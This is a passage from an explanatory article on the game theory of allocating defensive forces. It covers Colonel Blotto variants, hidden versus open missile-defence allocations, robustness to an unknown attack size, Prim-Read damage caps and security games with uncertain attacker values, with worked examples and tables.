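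The defender can expect to keep something until the attacker has 21 troops, enough to send seven to every field. If the attacker has 20 or fewer, some field faces at most six attackers, and a defender who posts all six troops on a random field has at least a 1/3 chance of choosing that field.

Secrecy helps the defender most against three, six or nine attackers, the sizes at which the open defence loses another whole field. It helps less just before each of these sizes, and not at all against five attackers. With five troops, the attacker can hold the defender to an average of two fields by playing (4,1,0) or (3,2,0) equally often, in random order. A garrison of t troops, up to four, then falls with probability (4 − t)/6. Because the defender has six troops across three fields, the three probabilities add up to (12 − 6)/6 = 1. Putting more than four troops on a field only wastes them, so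 every defence loses at least one field on average.

A defender who needs a majority has another reason to prefer the fixed split against four or five attackers. Against four, the mixture averages 2.2 fields, but the defender sometimes keeps only one. Every majority-safe allocation has garrisons of three or fewer, so the attack (4,0,0) always takes a field from it. The defender must therefore choose between a certain two fields and a higher average. Against three attackers, the defender can have both, because every allocation in the mixture that averages 2.5 fields is majority-safe.

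### Formulas for any two armies

Matheson's solution rests on the idea that one side "dominates" and spreads its troops over every field, while the other side covers only some of them. When the defender dominates, let L be the largest force that the attacker sends to one field. It is the smaller of A and the number obtained by rounding 2D/n down and adding 1. The defender then loses an average of

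2A(nL − D)/(nL(L + 1))

fields. With six troops on each side and three fields, L is 5, and the formula gives 12 × 9/90 = 1.2. With three attackers L is 3, and the loss is 6 × 3/36 = 0.5.

When the attacker dominates, the same formula works with the roles reversed. An attacker who sends y troops to a field with x defenders wins if y − 1 is at least x. Matheson therefore treats one attacking troop on each field as a target, which the other A − n attackers protect and the defender's troops try to destroy. With nine attackers on three fields, six attackers protect three targets against six defenders. They save an average of 1.8 targets, so the attacker wins 1.8 fields on average and the defender keeps 1.2, as in the table.

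In general, replacing A with D and D with A − n in the formula gives the average number of fields the defender keeps:

2D(nL − A + n)/(nL(L + 1))

Here L is the smaller of D and ⌊2(A − n)/n⌋ + 1, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The first formula applies when ⌊2A/n⌋ ≤ ⌊2D/n⌋ + 1, and the second applies otherwise. Extremely unequal forces, where one side can almost guarantee a complete win, need separate formulas.

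Matheson proved that neither side can improve on these results if real allocations can produce the required spreads of troops. Outside the extreme cases, Matheson had strong evidence that such allocations always exist, but no general proof. In the running example, they exist for every attack of 3 to 15 troops.

The share of fields lost usually depends on the average number of troops per field, not on the size of the game. In Matheson's main example, the attacker and defender each have five weapons for four targets. The attack destroys an average of 35/24 targets, or about 36%. With 480 targets and 600 weapons on each side, it destroys 175, the same share.

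### Strauch's solution for many targets

Large games have simpler formulas. Ralph Strauch derived them in *"Shell Game" Aspects of Mobile Terminal ABM Systems*, a December 1967 RAND memorandum on what a missile defence gains by hiding its deployment. *Robustness of Preallocated Preferential Defense with Assumed Attack Size* (Bracken, Falk and Tai, 1986) sets out the solution. Each interceptor stops one missile, so a target survives if it has at least as many interceptors as incoming missiles, which is the running example's rule for draws.

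Let a = A/n be the average number of missiles per target and d = D/n the average number of interceptors. If both are whole numbers, the expected share of targets that survive is

d/(2a − 1) when a is greater than d

1 − a/(2d + 1) when a is at most d

In the second case, the defender gives each target between 0 and 2d interceptors, with each number equally likely, as in the 0-to-4 mixture. The attacker leaves some targets alone and sends each of the others between 1 and 2d missiles, again with each number equally likely.

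In the first case, the attacker sends every target between 1 and 2a − 1 missiles, with each number equally likely. An interceptor then adds at most 1/(2a − 1) to the chance of saving its target. The defender leaves a fraction 1 − d/a of the targets without interceptors and gives each of the others between 1 and 2a − 1, again with each number equally likely.

Bracken and colleagues work through two attacks on 1,000 targets defended by 6,000 interceptors. The last column below gives the result if the defender instead posts six interceptors at every target in plain view, so that the attacker needs seven missiles to hit each target.

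| Missiles | Targets left alone by one side | Expected survival, hidden defence | Targets saved, visible even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | the defender gives no interceptors to 1/3 | 6/17, or about 353 targets | 0 |
| 3,000 | the attacker sends no missiles to 7/13 | 10/13, or about 769 targets | 572 |

Against the smaller attack, hiding the interceptors saves about as many targets on average as doubling their number. A visible defence with 12,000 interceptors would place 12 at each target and lose one target for every 13 missiles. The hidden defence chooses the number at each target at random, with every number from 0 to 12 equally likely, and also loses an average of one target for every 13 missiles. Against the larger attack, a visible defence would need 12,929 interceptors to guarantee saving 353 targets. In both cases, however, the visible defence guarantees how many targets survive,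 while the hidden defence achieves its number only on average.

Strauch's formulas require each side to have at least as many weapons as the largest force the formulas assign to a single target. This condition is easily met with thousands of weapons, but it can fail in a small game. For three fields and six defenders, the formulas correctly give the defender 1.8, 1.2 and 0.86 fields against 6, 9 and 12 attackers. Against three attackers they give 2.4 instead of 2.5, because they sometimes assign four attackers to one field. Against 15 they give 0.67 instead of 0.57, because they assign garrisons larger than the defender's whole army.

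All these results assume that each side knows the size of the other's force, and planning for the wrong attack size can be costly.

### Divisible troops and the force ratio

When troops are divisible, the solution depends on the ratio between the two forces. Suppose that the stronger side has S troops, the weaker side has W, and there are at least three equal fields. Kovenock and Roberson summarise Roberson's 2006 solution in their survey of conflicts with multiple battlefields. If W/S is greater than 2/n, the weaker side expects to win

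nW/(2S)

fields. Its share of the fields is therefore half the force ratio. With three-quarters of the stronger side's troops, for example, it expects three-eighths of the fields.

In every equilibrium, the stronger side's force on each field is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 2S/n. The weaker side leaves each field empty with probability 1 − W/S and otherwise draws its force from the same range. If the weaker side puts w troops on a field, it wins that field with probability at most wn/(2S). It therefore wins at most nW/(2S) fields on average, however it divides its force.

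Strauch's formulas give nearly the same result. With 6,000 interceptors against 9,000 missiles, the defender's share is half the force ratio, or 1/3, compared with Strauch's 6/17. With 6,000 interceptors against 3,000 missiles, the defender is the stronger side and its share is 3/4, compared with Strauch's 10/13. Strauch's figures are slightly higher because draws go to the defender, and draws are common when weapons come in whole units.

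The half-ratio formula stops working when W/S falls below 2/n, because the weaker side must sometimes put as many as 2S/n troops on one field and no longer has that many. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, explain that as its relative strength falls, the weaker side concentrates on smaller and smaller random groups of fields until the groups can't get any smaller. Its share then drops below half the force ratio. Once W/S is below 1/n, the stronger side can send more than W troops to every field, and the weaker side wins nothing.

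With three fields, the formula applies only if the weaker side has at least two-thirds as many troops as the stronger side. This minimum falls to one-fifth with ten fields and 1/500 with 1,000. Bichler and Ghosh confirm that the formula holds when the weaker side has exactly the minimum.

A defender with six divisible troops against 12 on three fields is well below the limit. The most it can secure is 2/3 of a field on average, less than the 0.75 it would get if its share of the fields were half the force ratio. To secure this, it chooses two fields at random and divides all six troops between them at a random point. The attacker can hold it to almost exactly that by sending just over six troops to one random field and dividing the rest at random between the other two.

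### Why the weaker side leaves fields empty

A weak side that defends every field has too few troops on each. Leaving a field undefended can therefore make sense, even though the attacker can take it with almost no troops.

Suppose a defender with six divisible troops faces an attacker with nine on three fields. If the defender places a random number of troops on each field, drawn uniformly from 0 to 4, an attacker who sends y troops to a field, up to four, wins it with probability y/4. The nine attacking troops then win 2.25 fields on average, and the defender keeps 0.75.

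Suppose the defender instead picks two fields at random and divides its six troops between them at a random point. Each field is now empty with probability 1/3, and otherwise its garrison is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 6. An attacking force of y troops takes the field with probability

1/3 + (2/3)(y/6) = 1/3 + y/9

If nine attackers cover all three fields, they take 1 + 1 = 2 of them on average, so the defender keeps one field instead of 0.75.

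The difference comes from the larger garrisons. To be sure of winning a field, the attacker needs slightly more than four troops against the first defence and more than six against the second. The defender has to leave a field empty to make the garrisons this large, but the attacker does not know which field it is, so it sends troops there that would have been useful elsewhere.

The defender must therefore choose the empty field at random and keep it secret. In the whole-number game with ten attackers and six defenders, the defender's best mixture always leaves one field empty, and the defender keeps 1.07 fields on average. If the attacker knew which field was empty, it could take that field with one troop and send nine to the other two, and the defender could expect to keep only 0.75 fields.

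Auctions also help explain why only the weaker side gives up fields. Kovenock and Roberson's survey compares each field to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder wins. A troop sent to one field is unavailable for the others, so there is an implicit limit on how many troops a field is worth to each side. The limit is 2S/n for the weaker side and 2S²/(nW) for the stronger side, or about 5.3 and 7.1 troops when six troops face eight on three fields. The bidder with the higher limit bids in every auction, while the other stays out of some, in this case a quarter of them.

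This behaviour depends on the rule that the larger force wins the whole field. The survey contrasts this rule with a 1958 model by Friedman, in which a side's chance of winning a field equals its share of the troops there. An extra troop then raises that chance most where a side has few troops, so neither side leaves a field empty, and both divide their troops in proportion to the fields' values. The weaker side wins W/(W + S) of the total value on average. With six troops against nine, it gets 40%, compared with one-third when the larger force always wins.

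The stronger side may not want to use its whole army if unused troops are worth something elsewhere. Kvasov and Roberson studied this version of the game. If a field is worth v troops and the weaker side commits all of its W troops, the stronger side uses no more than

√(nvW/2)

troops. Suppose each of three fields is worth eight troops, and the weaker side has six. The stronger side then sends about 8.5 troops, even if it has 12, because the extra fields it could expect to win are worth less than the other 3.5 troops.

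### Whole troops when a draw counts for neither side

Roberson's solution does not apply directly when troops cannot be split into fractions. Under the usual rule that a draw counts for neither side, the solution also depends on whether the stronger side can divide its force evenly and whether the weaker side has an even or odd number of troops.

Hart's method for equal forces also solves some unequal games. If the stronger side has S troops, there are n fields, and q is S/n rounded down, the method works when the weaker side has more than nq troops. On three fields, this includes 11 troops against 10 and 8 against 7. If n divides S exactly, the method works only for equal forces.

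Dziubiński extended the solution to much weaker opponents in 2025. This table uses ten troops on three fields to show which cases are known, counting each draw as half a field.

| Weaker side's troops | Fields the weaker side expects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | the stronger side can win every field openly |
| 3 | 0.33 | solved by Dziubiński |
| 4 or 5 | no general formula | open |
| 6 | 0.92 | solved by Dziubiński |
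| 7 | 1.04 | solved by Dziubiński |
| 8 | 1.22 | solved by Dziubiński |
| 9 | 1.35 | solved by Dziubiński |
| 10 | 1.5 | solved by Hart |

With three troops, the weaker side can't win a field outright, because the stronger side puts three troops on each of two random fields and four on the other. The best the weaker side can do is send all three troops to one random field, where it draws two-thirds of the time.

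The eighth troop gains the weaker side 0.18 fields, while the seventh and the ninth gain only 0.125 each, because an odd army cannot produce the all-even General Lotto spread. When W is odd, n does not divide S, and W is between 2q + 1 and nq, Dziubiński finds that the stronger side's wins minus its losses, averaged per field, are higher by

m/((S − R)(S + n − R))

than the formula for even armies would give. Here R is the remainder when n divides S, and m is the larger of R and n − R. With ten troops against seven on three fields, the correction is 2/108, which raises the stronger side's result from 0.287 to 0.306. In the divisible game it would be 0.3. The weaker side's odd number costs it more here than it gains from its opponent's uneven division.

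When n does not divide S, the main range without a general formula runs from just above q to just below 2q. It corresponds roughly to the range where Roberson's half-ratio formula fails.

Dziubiński's construction also does not work for six games on three fields: seven troops against five, 13 against nine or 11, and 19 against 13, 15 or 17. If n divides S, the theorem requires S and n to be both odd or both even, so it does not cover six troops against five on three fields.

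### Two battlefields

With only two fields, a side's force on the first determines its force on the second, so the side has much less freedom to randomise. The result then changes in steps.

Suppose the defender keeps draws and the attacker has at least two more troops. Let k = A − D − 1. An attack takes both fields if the defender's garrison on the first field is one of k particular consecutive numbers. Otherwise the defender keeps exactly one field. The defender does best by choosing with equal probability among first garrisons of 0, k, 2k and so on, up to D, because no attack can take both fields against more than one of these allocations. With r such allocations, the defender keeps at least 1 − 1/r fields on average. The attacker can hold the defender to this average by dividing the numbers from 0 to D into r groups of at most k consecutive numbers, finding one attack for each group that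 takes both fields against every garrison in it, and choosing among these r attacks with equal probability.

With six defenders, the results are as follows.

| Attackers | Fields kept on average | Defender's first garrison |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | any |
| 8 | 6/7 | any number from 0 to 6, equally likely |
| 9 | 3/4 | 0, 2, 4 or 6, equally likely |
| 10 | 2/3 | 0, 3 or 6, equally likely |
| 11 to 13 | 1/2 | 0 or 6, equally likely |
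| 14 or more | 0 | any |

On two fields, an attacker with 11 troops gains nothing from adding two more, but adding a third guarantees winning both fields. On three fields, each troop added as the attacker's total rises from three to 15 lowers the defender's expected result.

*Discrete Colonel Blotto games with two battlefields* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the value of every two-field game with whole troops, under the rule that draws count for neither side. It also covers games in which only one side's troops are divisible, and compares the results with the fully divisible game that Gross and Wagner solved. According to Dziubiński, the paper describes the optimal strategies directly when the armies differ by one troop and in some other cases, but for the rest it mostly gives conditions that an optimal strategy must meet. Dziubiński adds explicit strategies for some games in which the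 weaker side has about half as many troops as the stronger side.

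## What if the defender does not know how strong the attacker is?

An open defender of equal fields loses nothing by not knowing A, because the even split is best against every attack size. When fields differ in value, a defender who does not know A can do worse than one who does.

In the earlier example, the three fields are worth 3, 2 and 1 points and the defender has seven troops. Against four attackers, (4,2,1) and (4,3,0) are both among the best allocations. Against three attackers, the defender can limit its loss to 1 point only by putting at least three troops on each of the two most valuable fields, which leaves (3,3,1), (4,3,0) and (3,4,0). Six attackers can take the fields worth 3 and 1 from any of these, for a loss of 4. Against (4,2,1) they can take only 3 points, so no allocation is best against both three and six attackers.

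Preparing for the worst case can leave the defender exposed to small attacks, or fail to single out an allocation. Extra troops never hurt the attacker, so the worst case over a range of attack sizes is the largest attack. A defender who expects up to eight attackers would choose (7,0,0), the only allocation that limits the loss to 3 against eight. But (7,0,0) also loses 3 points to just two attackers, against whom (3,2,2) loses nothing. If there could be ten or more attackers, every allocation loses everything in the worst case, so the defender has no basis for choosing between them.

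### Regret

Regret measures what the defender loses by not knowing the attack size. If L(x, A) is the value that allocation x loses to A attackers, its regret is

L(x, A) − the minimum over x′ of L(x′, A)

The second term is the smallest loss that any allocation could have achieved against that attack.

| Attackers | Smallest possible loss | Loss with (4,3,0) | Regret of (4,3,0) | Loss with (4,2,1) | Regret of (4,2,1) |
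|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Over this range, each allocation has a largest regret of 1, and no single allocation has a smaller one. A defender who thinks six attackers are more likely than three should choose (4,2,1).

If the attacker must choose how many troops to send before the defender moves, the defender can halve the largest regret by tossing a coin to choose between the two allocations. Its expected loss is then 1.5 against three attackers and 3.5 against six, each 0.5 above the minimum. This works even if the attacker sees the result of the toss, because the attacker can no longer change the number of troops.

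A wider range of attack sizes can break the tie. Against eight attackers, (4,2,1) loses 5 points and (4,3,0) loses 4, while (7,0,0) would lose 3. Over all attack sizes, the largest regret is therefore 2 for (4,2,1) but still 1 for (4,3,0).

### Planning a secret defence for the wrong attack

In the running example, the 0-to-4 mixture is optimal against any attack of four to nine troops. A defender who hides its allocation therefore loses nothing by knowing only that A lies in this range. Outside that range, the defender needs a different mixture.

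In their 1986 report, Bracken and colleagues measured how much a defender loses by guessing the attack size wrong. The defender has 1,000 equal targets, assumes an attack size and uses Strauch's optimal plan for that size. In the version worst for the defender, the attacker knows the assumed size and uses a linear program to find its best reply, but it cannot see how many interceptors guard each target.

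With 3,000 interceptors, the three plans in the report look like this:

- **Plan for 3,000 missiles or fewer:** each target gets between 0 and 6 interceptors, with each number equally likely.
- **Plan for 6,000 missiles:** half the targets get no interceptors, and the others get between 1 and 11.
- **Plan for 9,000 missiles:** two-thirds of the targets get no interceptors, and the others get between 1 and 17.

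Against all three plans, the attacker does best by sending the same number of missiles to every target. A target then survives i missiles if it has at least i interceptors. The table gives the expected number of surviving targets.

| Missiles sent | Best possible | Plan for up to 3,000 | Plan for 6,000 | Plan for 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 857 | 857 | 500 | 333 |
| 3,000 | 571 | 571 | 409 | 294 |
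| 6,000 | 273 | 143 | 273 | 235 |
| 9,000 | 176 | 0 | 136 | 176 |
| 12,000 | 130 | 0 | 0 | 118 |
| 18,000 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plan for small attacks is optimal up to 4,000 missiles but saves nothing against 7,000, because seven missiles per target beat its largest garrison. The plan for 6,000 missiles fails completely at 12,000, and the plan for 9,000 fails at 18,000.

A defence planned for a large attack does badly against a small one because it leaves many targets undefended. Against 1,000 missiles, the defence planned for 6,000 saves less than 60% of the best possible number of targets, even though the defender has three interceptors for every missile.

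Bracken and colleagues also considered an attacker who does not know the defender's assumption and plays the usual optimal attack for its own numbers. Underestimating the attack then does the defender no harm. Against the usual attack, each interceptor at a target is equally useful up to a certain number, and a defence planned for a smaller attack never places more than that number there.

Overestimating the attacker still does harm. Against the usual attack with 3,000 missiles, only the first six interceptors at a target are useful, but the plan for 6,000 sometimes places 11 at one target. It saves about 474 targets instead of 571. The total failures in the table therefore occur only when the attacker has learned which plan the defender is using.

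### Plans for a range of attack sizes

Bracken, Brooks and Falk (1987), in *Robust preallocated preferential defense*, look for a plan that does well over a range of attack sizes. The attacker may choose any size in the range and make the best attack of that size.

The plan's score at each attacker size is its expected survival divided by the best expected survival possible for a defender who knew the size. The robust plan has the highest minimum score across the range. If that minimum is 0.8, the defender saves, on average, at least 80% of what it could have saved by knowing the size, whatever size in the range the attacker turns out to be.

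A linear program can find this plan. Let yⱼ be the share of targets with j interceptors, and let Tᵢ be the share with at least i, so that

Tᵢ = yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁ + yᵢ₊₂ + …

The yⱼ must add up to 1 and use no more interceptors than the defender has. For each attack size, let μ be the average number of missiles per target and V(μ) the best possible survival rate. The program also chooses two numbers, α and β, for that size, and makes the score ρ as large as possible subject to

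α + βi ≤ Tᵢ for every number of missiles i

α + βμ ≥ ρV(μ)

The first condition defines a straight line that never rises above the survival rates Tᵢ, so any attack that averages μ missiles per target leaves at least α + βμ of the targets standing, however the attacker mixes heavy and light strikes. The second condition makes this lower bound high enough. By the duality theorem, some line exactly matches the result of the attacker's best reply, so the program does not underestimate what a plan can guarantee.

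The 1986 report gives results for two ranges.

| Interceptors | Guaranteed score, 1,000 to 12,000 missiles | Guaranteed score, 1,000 to 18,000 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 65% | 57% |
| 6,000 | 83% | 70% |
| 9,000 | 96% | 82% |

Not knowing the attack size is less of a disadvantage when the defender has more interceptors. With 9,000 interceptors, a single plan is optimal against every attack of up to 10,000 missiles, so it needs only a small change to cover attacks of up to 12,000.

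With 3,000 interceptors the compromise is much more expensive. The table shows how many targets the two robust plans save.

| Missiles sent | Best possible | Robust plan for 1,000 to 12,000 | Robust plan for 1,000 to 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 857 | 558 | 490 |
| 3,000 | 571 | 372 | 327 |
| 6,000 | 273 | 177 | 156 |
| 9,000 | 176 | 131 | 101 |
| 12,000 | 130 | 85 | 84 |
| 18,000 | 86 | 0 | 49 |

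The first robust plan leaves 44% of the targets undefended and places as many as 17 interceptors at a few others. Against 1,000 missiles, it does worse than an open defence with three interceptors at every target, which would save 750 targets. But the open defence loses every target against 4,000 missiles.

Bracken and colleagues describe the robust plan as insurance against doing very poorly relative to the best possible result. They acknowledge that it may not be better at most attack sizes. The plan for 9,000 missiles saves more targets than the first robust plan at every whole thousand from 5,000 to 17,000. It does worse only against smaller attacks, where it saves far fewer.

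It also matters whether plans are compared with the best possible by ratio or by difference. At 1,000 missiles, the first robust plan saves about 300 fewer targets than the best possible. The plan for up to 3,000 missiles falls short by at most 231 targets, at 7,000 missiles, so its largest regret is smaller, even though its score there is zero.

A defender who wants to minimise the largest regret can replace the ratio in the linear program with a difference. For attacks of 1,000 to 12,000 missiles, in steps of 1,000, the resulting plan's regret is never more than about 103 targets. It saves about 755 targets from 1,000 missiles but only 28 from 12,000, where the first robust plan saves 85. Using differences makes sense if every lost target counts equally, but a defender who especially wants something to survive a huge attack would do better with ratios.

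The method also works when targets differ. *Robust Preallocated Preferential Defense Model* describes a computer model that accepts identical or different targets and a range of attack sizes.

### When the defender knows the odds

A defender may know how likely each attack size is without knowing which one is coming. In *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021) solve a case where one side has either a large or a small force, with known probabilities, and only that side knows which. As in any General Lotto game, the number of troops a side deploys has to stay within the size of its force only on average.

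Suppose the attacker is equally likely to have the same force as the defender or three times as much. The defender can expect 25% of the total value, the same as against an attacker who always has twice its force. If the defender learned the attacker's true strength before each battle, it would average 33%, about eight percentage points more.

Paarporn and colleagues prove that an attacker with an uncertain force never does better than one that always has the average force. The attacker cannot move spare troops from the occasions when it is strong to those when it is weak. If it has four times the defender's force half the time and no troops the other half, it wins 44% of the value on average, compared with 75% if it always had twice the defender's force.

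If the defender knows the probability of each possible attacker strength, the problem becomes an ordinary game over average payoffs, which has an equilibrium. Knowing only the range of strengths doesn't allow this averaging, so it remains open whether to judge a defence by regret, by ratios or by how it performs against the largest attack.

### Capping the damage per missile

R. C. Prim and W. T. Read developed another approach to unknown attack sizes in the late 1950s and early 1960s, while designing missile defences. An influential 1964 US government study on limiting the damage from nuclear war used their method. The defender sets a cap on the expected damage per attacking missile and looks for the smallest defence that stays within it. If the cap is s, the expected damage from an attack of k missiles is at most sk, for every k.

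*Nationwide Defense Against Nuclear Weapons* (Karr, 1981) explains why the permitted damage should grow in a straight line. A defended target should stay at least as attractive to the attacker as an undefended one until all the defended targets have fallen. Otherwise the attacker can ignore the defended targets, and the interceptors there are wasted. Among defences that meet this condition, straight-line growth minimises the maximum damage that any one missile can add.

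The attacker in this model sees the whole defence. If interceptors never miss, the game is the same as open Blotto, and Burr, Falk and Karr (1983), in *Integer Prim-Read Solutions to a Class of Target Defense Problems*, give a simple solution. A target worth vᵢ with xᵢ interceptors falls to xᵢ + 1 missiles, so the cap requires

vᵢ ≤ s(xᵢ + 1)

If every target meets this condition, so does any combination of them, because the permitted damage and the number of missiles add up in the same way. The cheapest defence therefore gives each target

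xᵢ = (vᵢ/s rounded up) − 1

For the fields worth 3, 2 and 1, capping the loss at 2/3 of a point per attacker gives (4,2,1), which uses exactly seven troops. Any lower cap would require at least eight, so the Prim-Read method selects (4,2,1) without using A. The allocation (4,3,0) has a smaller maximum regret over all attack sizes, but it exceeds the cap because a single attacker can take the empty field, which is worth 1 point.

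The defender can set the cap by dividing the total value of the targets by the number of missiles the attacker owns. With targets worth 6 points in total and nine missiles, this also gives 2/3. The cap still holds if the attacker keeps some missiles back or builds more.

Limiting the number of targets lost per missile does not prevent heavy losses from a large attack. In the secret defence of 1,000 targets with 3,000 interceptors, the plan for small attacks loses one target for every seven missiles. No other plan can guarantee a lower rate, because even the best defence against 3,000 missiles loses targets at that rate on average. But the same plan saves no targets from an attack of 7,000 missiles.

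### Finding the cheapest defence when interceptors can miss

Missiles in the Prim-Read model arrive one after another. If interceptors can miss, the defender must decide how many to fire at each missile without knowing how many will follow. The defender fixes a schedule in advance, with d₁ interceptors against the first missile at a target, d₂ against the second, and so on.

Let q be the probability that an interceptor misses, and let r be the cap divided by the target's value. The target survives the first k missiles with probability

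Pₖ = (1 − q^d₁)(1 − q^d₂) … (1 − q^dₖ)

and the cap requires Pₖ ≥ 1 − rk for every k. Since each target can meet its own cap separately, the defender can solve the problem one target at a time.

Burr and colleagues prove that a greedy rule finds the whole-number schedule that uses the fewest interceptors. The defender assigns the first missile the fewest interceptors that satisfy the cap for k = 1, then assigns the second missile the fewest that satisfy the cap for k = 2 given the first choice, and so on. The defender can stop when rk reaches 1, because the cap then allows the whole target to be lost.

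In one of their examples, each interceptor misses with probability 0.6 and r is 1/8. With four interceptors assigned to it, the first missile would get through with probability 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, which is just too high. With five, the probability falls to about 0.08. The full greedy schedule is (5,4,3,4,3,2,2), which uses 23 interceptors.

It is not obvious that the rule works, since spending more on an early missile might save interceptors later. An exchange argument shows that it cannot. Suppose a cheapest schedule agrees with the greedy one before missile k but sends a larger number, a, against that missile. Find the next missile that faces fewer than a interceptors, say b, and move one interceptor from missile k to it. The total stays the same, and the new schedule still respects the cap:

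- Missile k now faces a − 1 interceptors. This is at least the greedy number, so the cap still holds there.
- Any missiles between the two face at least a interceptors each. Because the greedy rule never spends more than it must, the probability of survival before missile k is less than r/q above the level required after it. With a − 1 interceptors, missile k therefore lowers that probability by less than r/q. Each missile that faces at least a interceptors lowers it by less than r, and the cap permits a fall of r per missile.
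- From the later missile onwards, the target is at least as likely to survive as before. This follows from an inequality in Burr and colleagues' paper, which holds whenever a is greater than b:

(1 − q^(a−1))(1 − q^(b+1)) ≥ (1 − q^a)(1 − q^b)

Repeating these moves turns the cheapest schedule into the greedy one without adding an interceptor, so no schedule can use fewer.

Other schedules can do slightly better with the same 23 interceptors. For example, putting the greedy numbers in descending order gives (5,4,4,3,3,2,2), which lowers the probability that three missiles destroy the target from 37% to 30% without changing the probability of destruction for other attack sizes.

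Burr and colleagues also apply the rule to American cities, using their 1980 populations as values. Each interceptor has an even chance of stopping a missile, and the cap is 200,000 expected deaths per missile. The smallest defence that meets this cap uses 414 interceptors, with 139 at New York and none at cities of 200,000 people or fewer. Allowing fractions of an interceptor reduces the total to 349, but rounding every fraction up gives 446, which is 32 more than solving directly in whole numbers.

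### When the attacker's aims are unknown

A defender may know the attacker's strength but not how much the attacker values each target. In the earlier two-site example, the defender loses 20 if an attack on site 1 succeeds and 10 if an attack on site 2 succeeds. Each of the defender's six units cuts an attack's chance of success by ten percentage points.

The allocation (1,5) is best for the defender if the attacker gains exactly 5 from success at site 1 and 9 from success at site 2. But if the attacker gains 6 from site 1, it attacks there, and the defender's expected loss is 18 instead of 5.

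*Robust Allocation of a Defensive Budget Considering an Attacker's Private Information* (Nikoofal and Zhuang, 2012) studies a defender who knows only an interval for each of the attacker's values, not how likely the values within it are. It uses two ideas from robust optimisation. The "budget of uncertainty" limits how far the values can depart from their estimates overall, and the "price of robustness" is what the defender gives up for protection. The paper also applies the model to real data.

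Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, first find which targets the attacker might strike under a given defence. For each target, they calculate the lowest and highest gain the attacker could expect. The attacker can always secure the largest of the lowest gains, so they might strike a target only if its highest gain is at least that large. The defender prepares for the worst loss among the targets that meet this condition.

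Suppose the attacker's gain is between 4 and 6 at site 1 and between 8 and 10 at site 2. With the allocation (2,4), an attack succeeds with probability 0.8 at site 1 and 0.6 at site 2. The attacker expects at most 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 from site 1 and at least 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 from site 2. If the defender moves slightly more to site 1, the attacker always prefers site 2, and the defender's expected loss is just over 6.

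| What the defender knows about the attacker's gains | Allocation | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 5 and 9 | (1,5) | 5 |
| between 4 and 6, and between 8 and 10 | just over 2 at site 1, the rest at site 2 | just over 6 |
| nothing | (5⅓, ⅔) | 9.33 |

Rough knowledge of the attacker is valuable. Allowing for the intervals raises the expected loss by about 1, while ignoring them risks a loss of 18. This knowledge no longer reduces the worst-case loss once the attacker's highest possible gain at site 1 is at least twice its lowest possible gain at site 2. The defender then does best to protect against an attack on either site.

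With many targets, listing every possible set at risk would take too long, so Kiekintveld and colleagues test whether the defender can reach a particular result. For each target, they calculate the least protection that either makes an attack there acceptable or makes the target too unattractive to strike. If the total is within the defender's resources, they try a better result, and otherwise a worse one. The time needed grows only with the square of the number of targets.

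Planning for the worst case can still be too cautious when the intervals are wide. In *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues propose minimising the largest regret instead.

The two-site example shows the difference when the defender knows nothing about the attacker's values. If the attacker cares only about site 1, an informed defender would put everything there and expect to lose 8. If the attacker cares only about site 2, an informed defender would expect to lose 4. The cautious allocation, (5⅓, ⅔), loses 9.33 in both cases, so its regret reaches 5.33 in the second. The allocation (4,2) loses 12 in the first case and 8 in the second, so its regret is 4 in both. No allocation has a smaller maximum regret, but this one risks a loss of 12 instead of 9.33.
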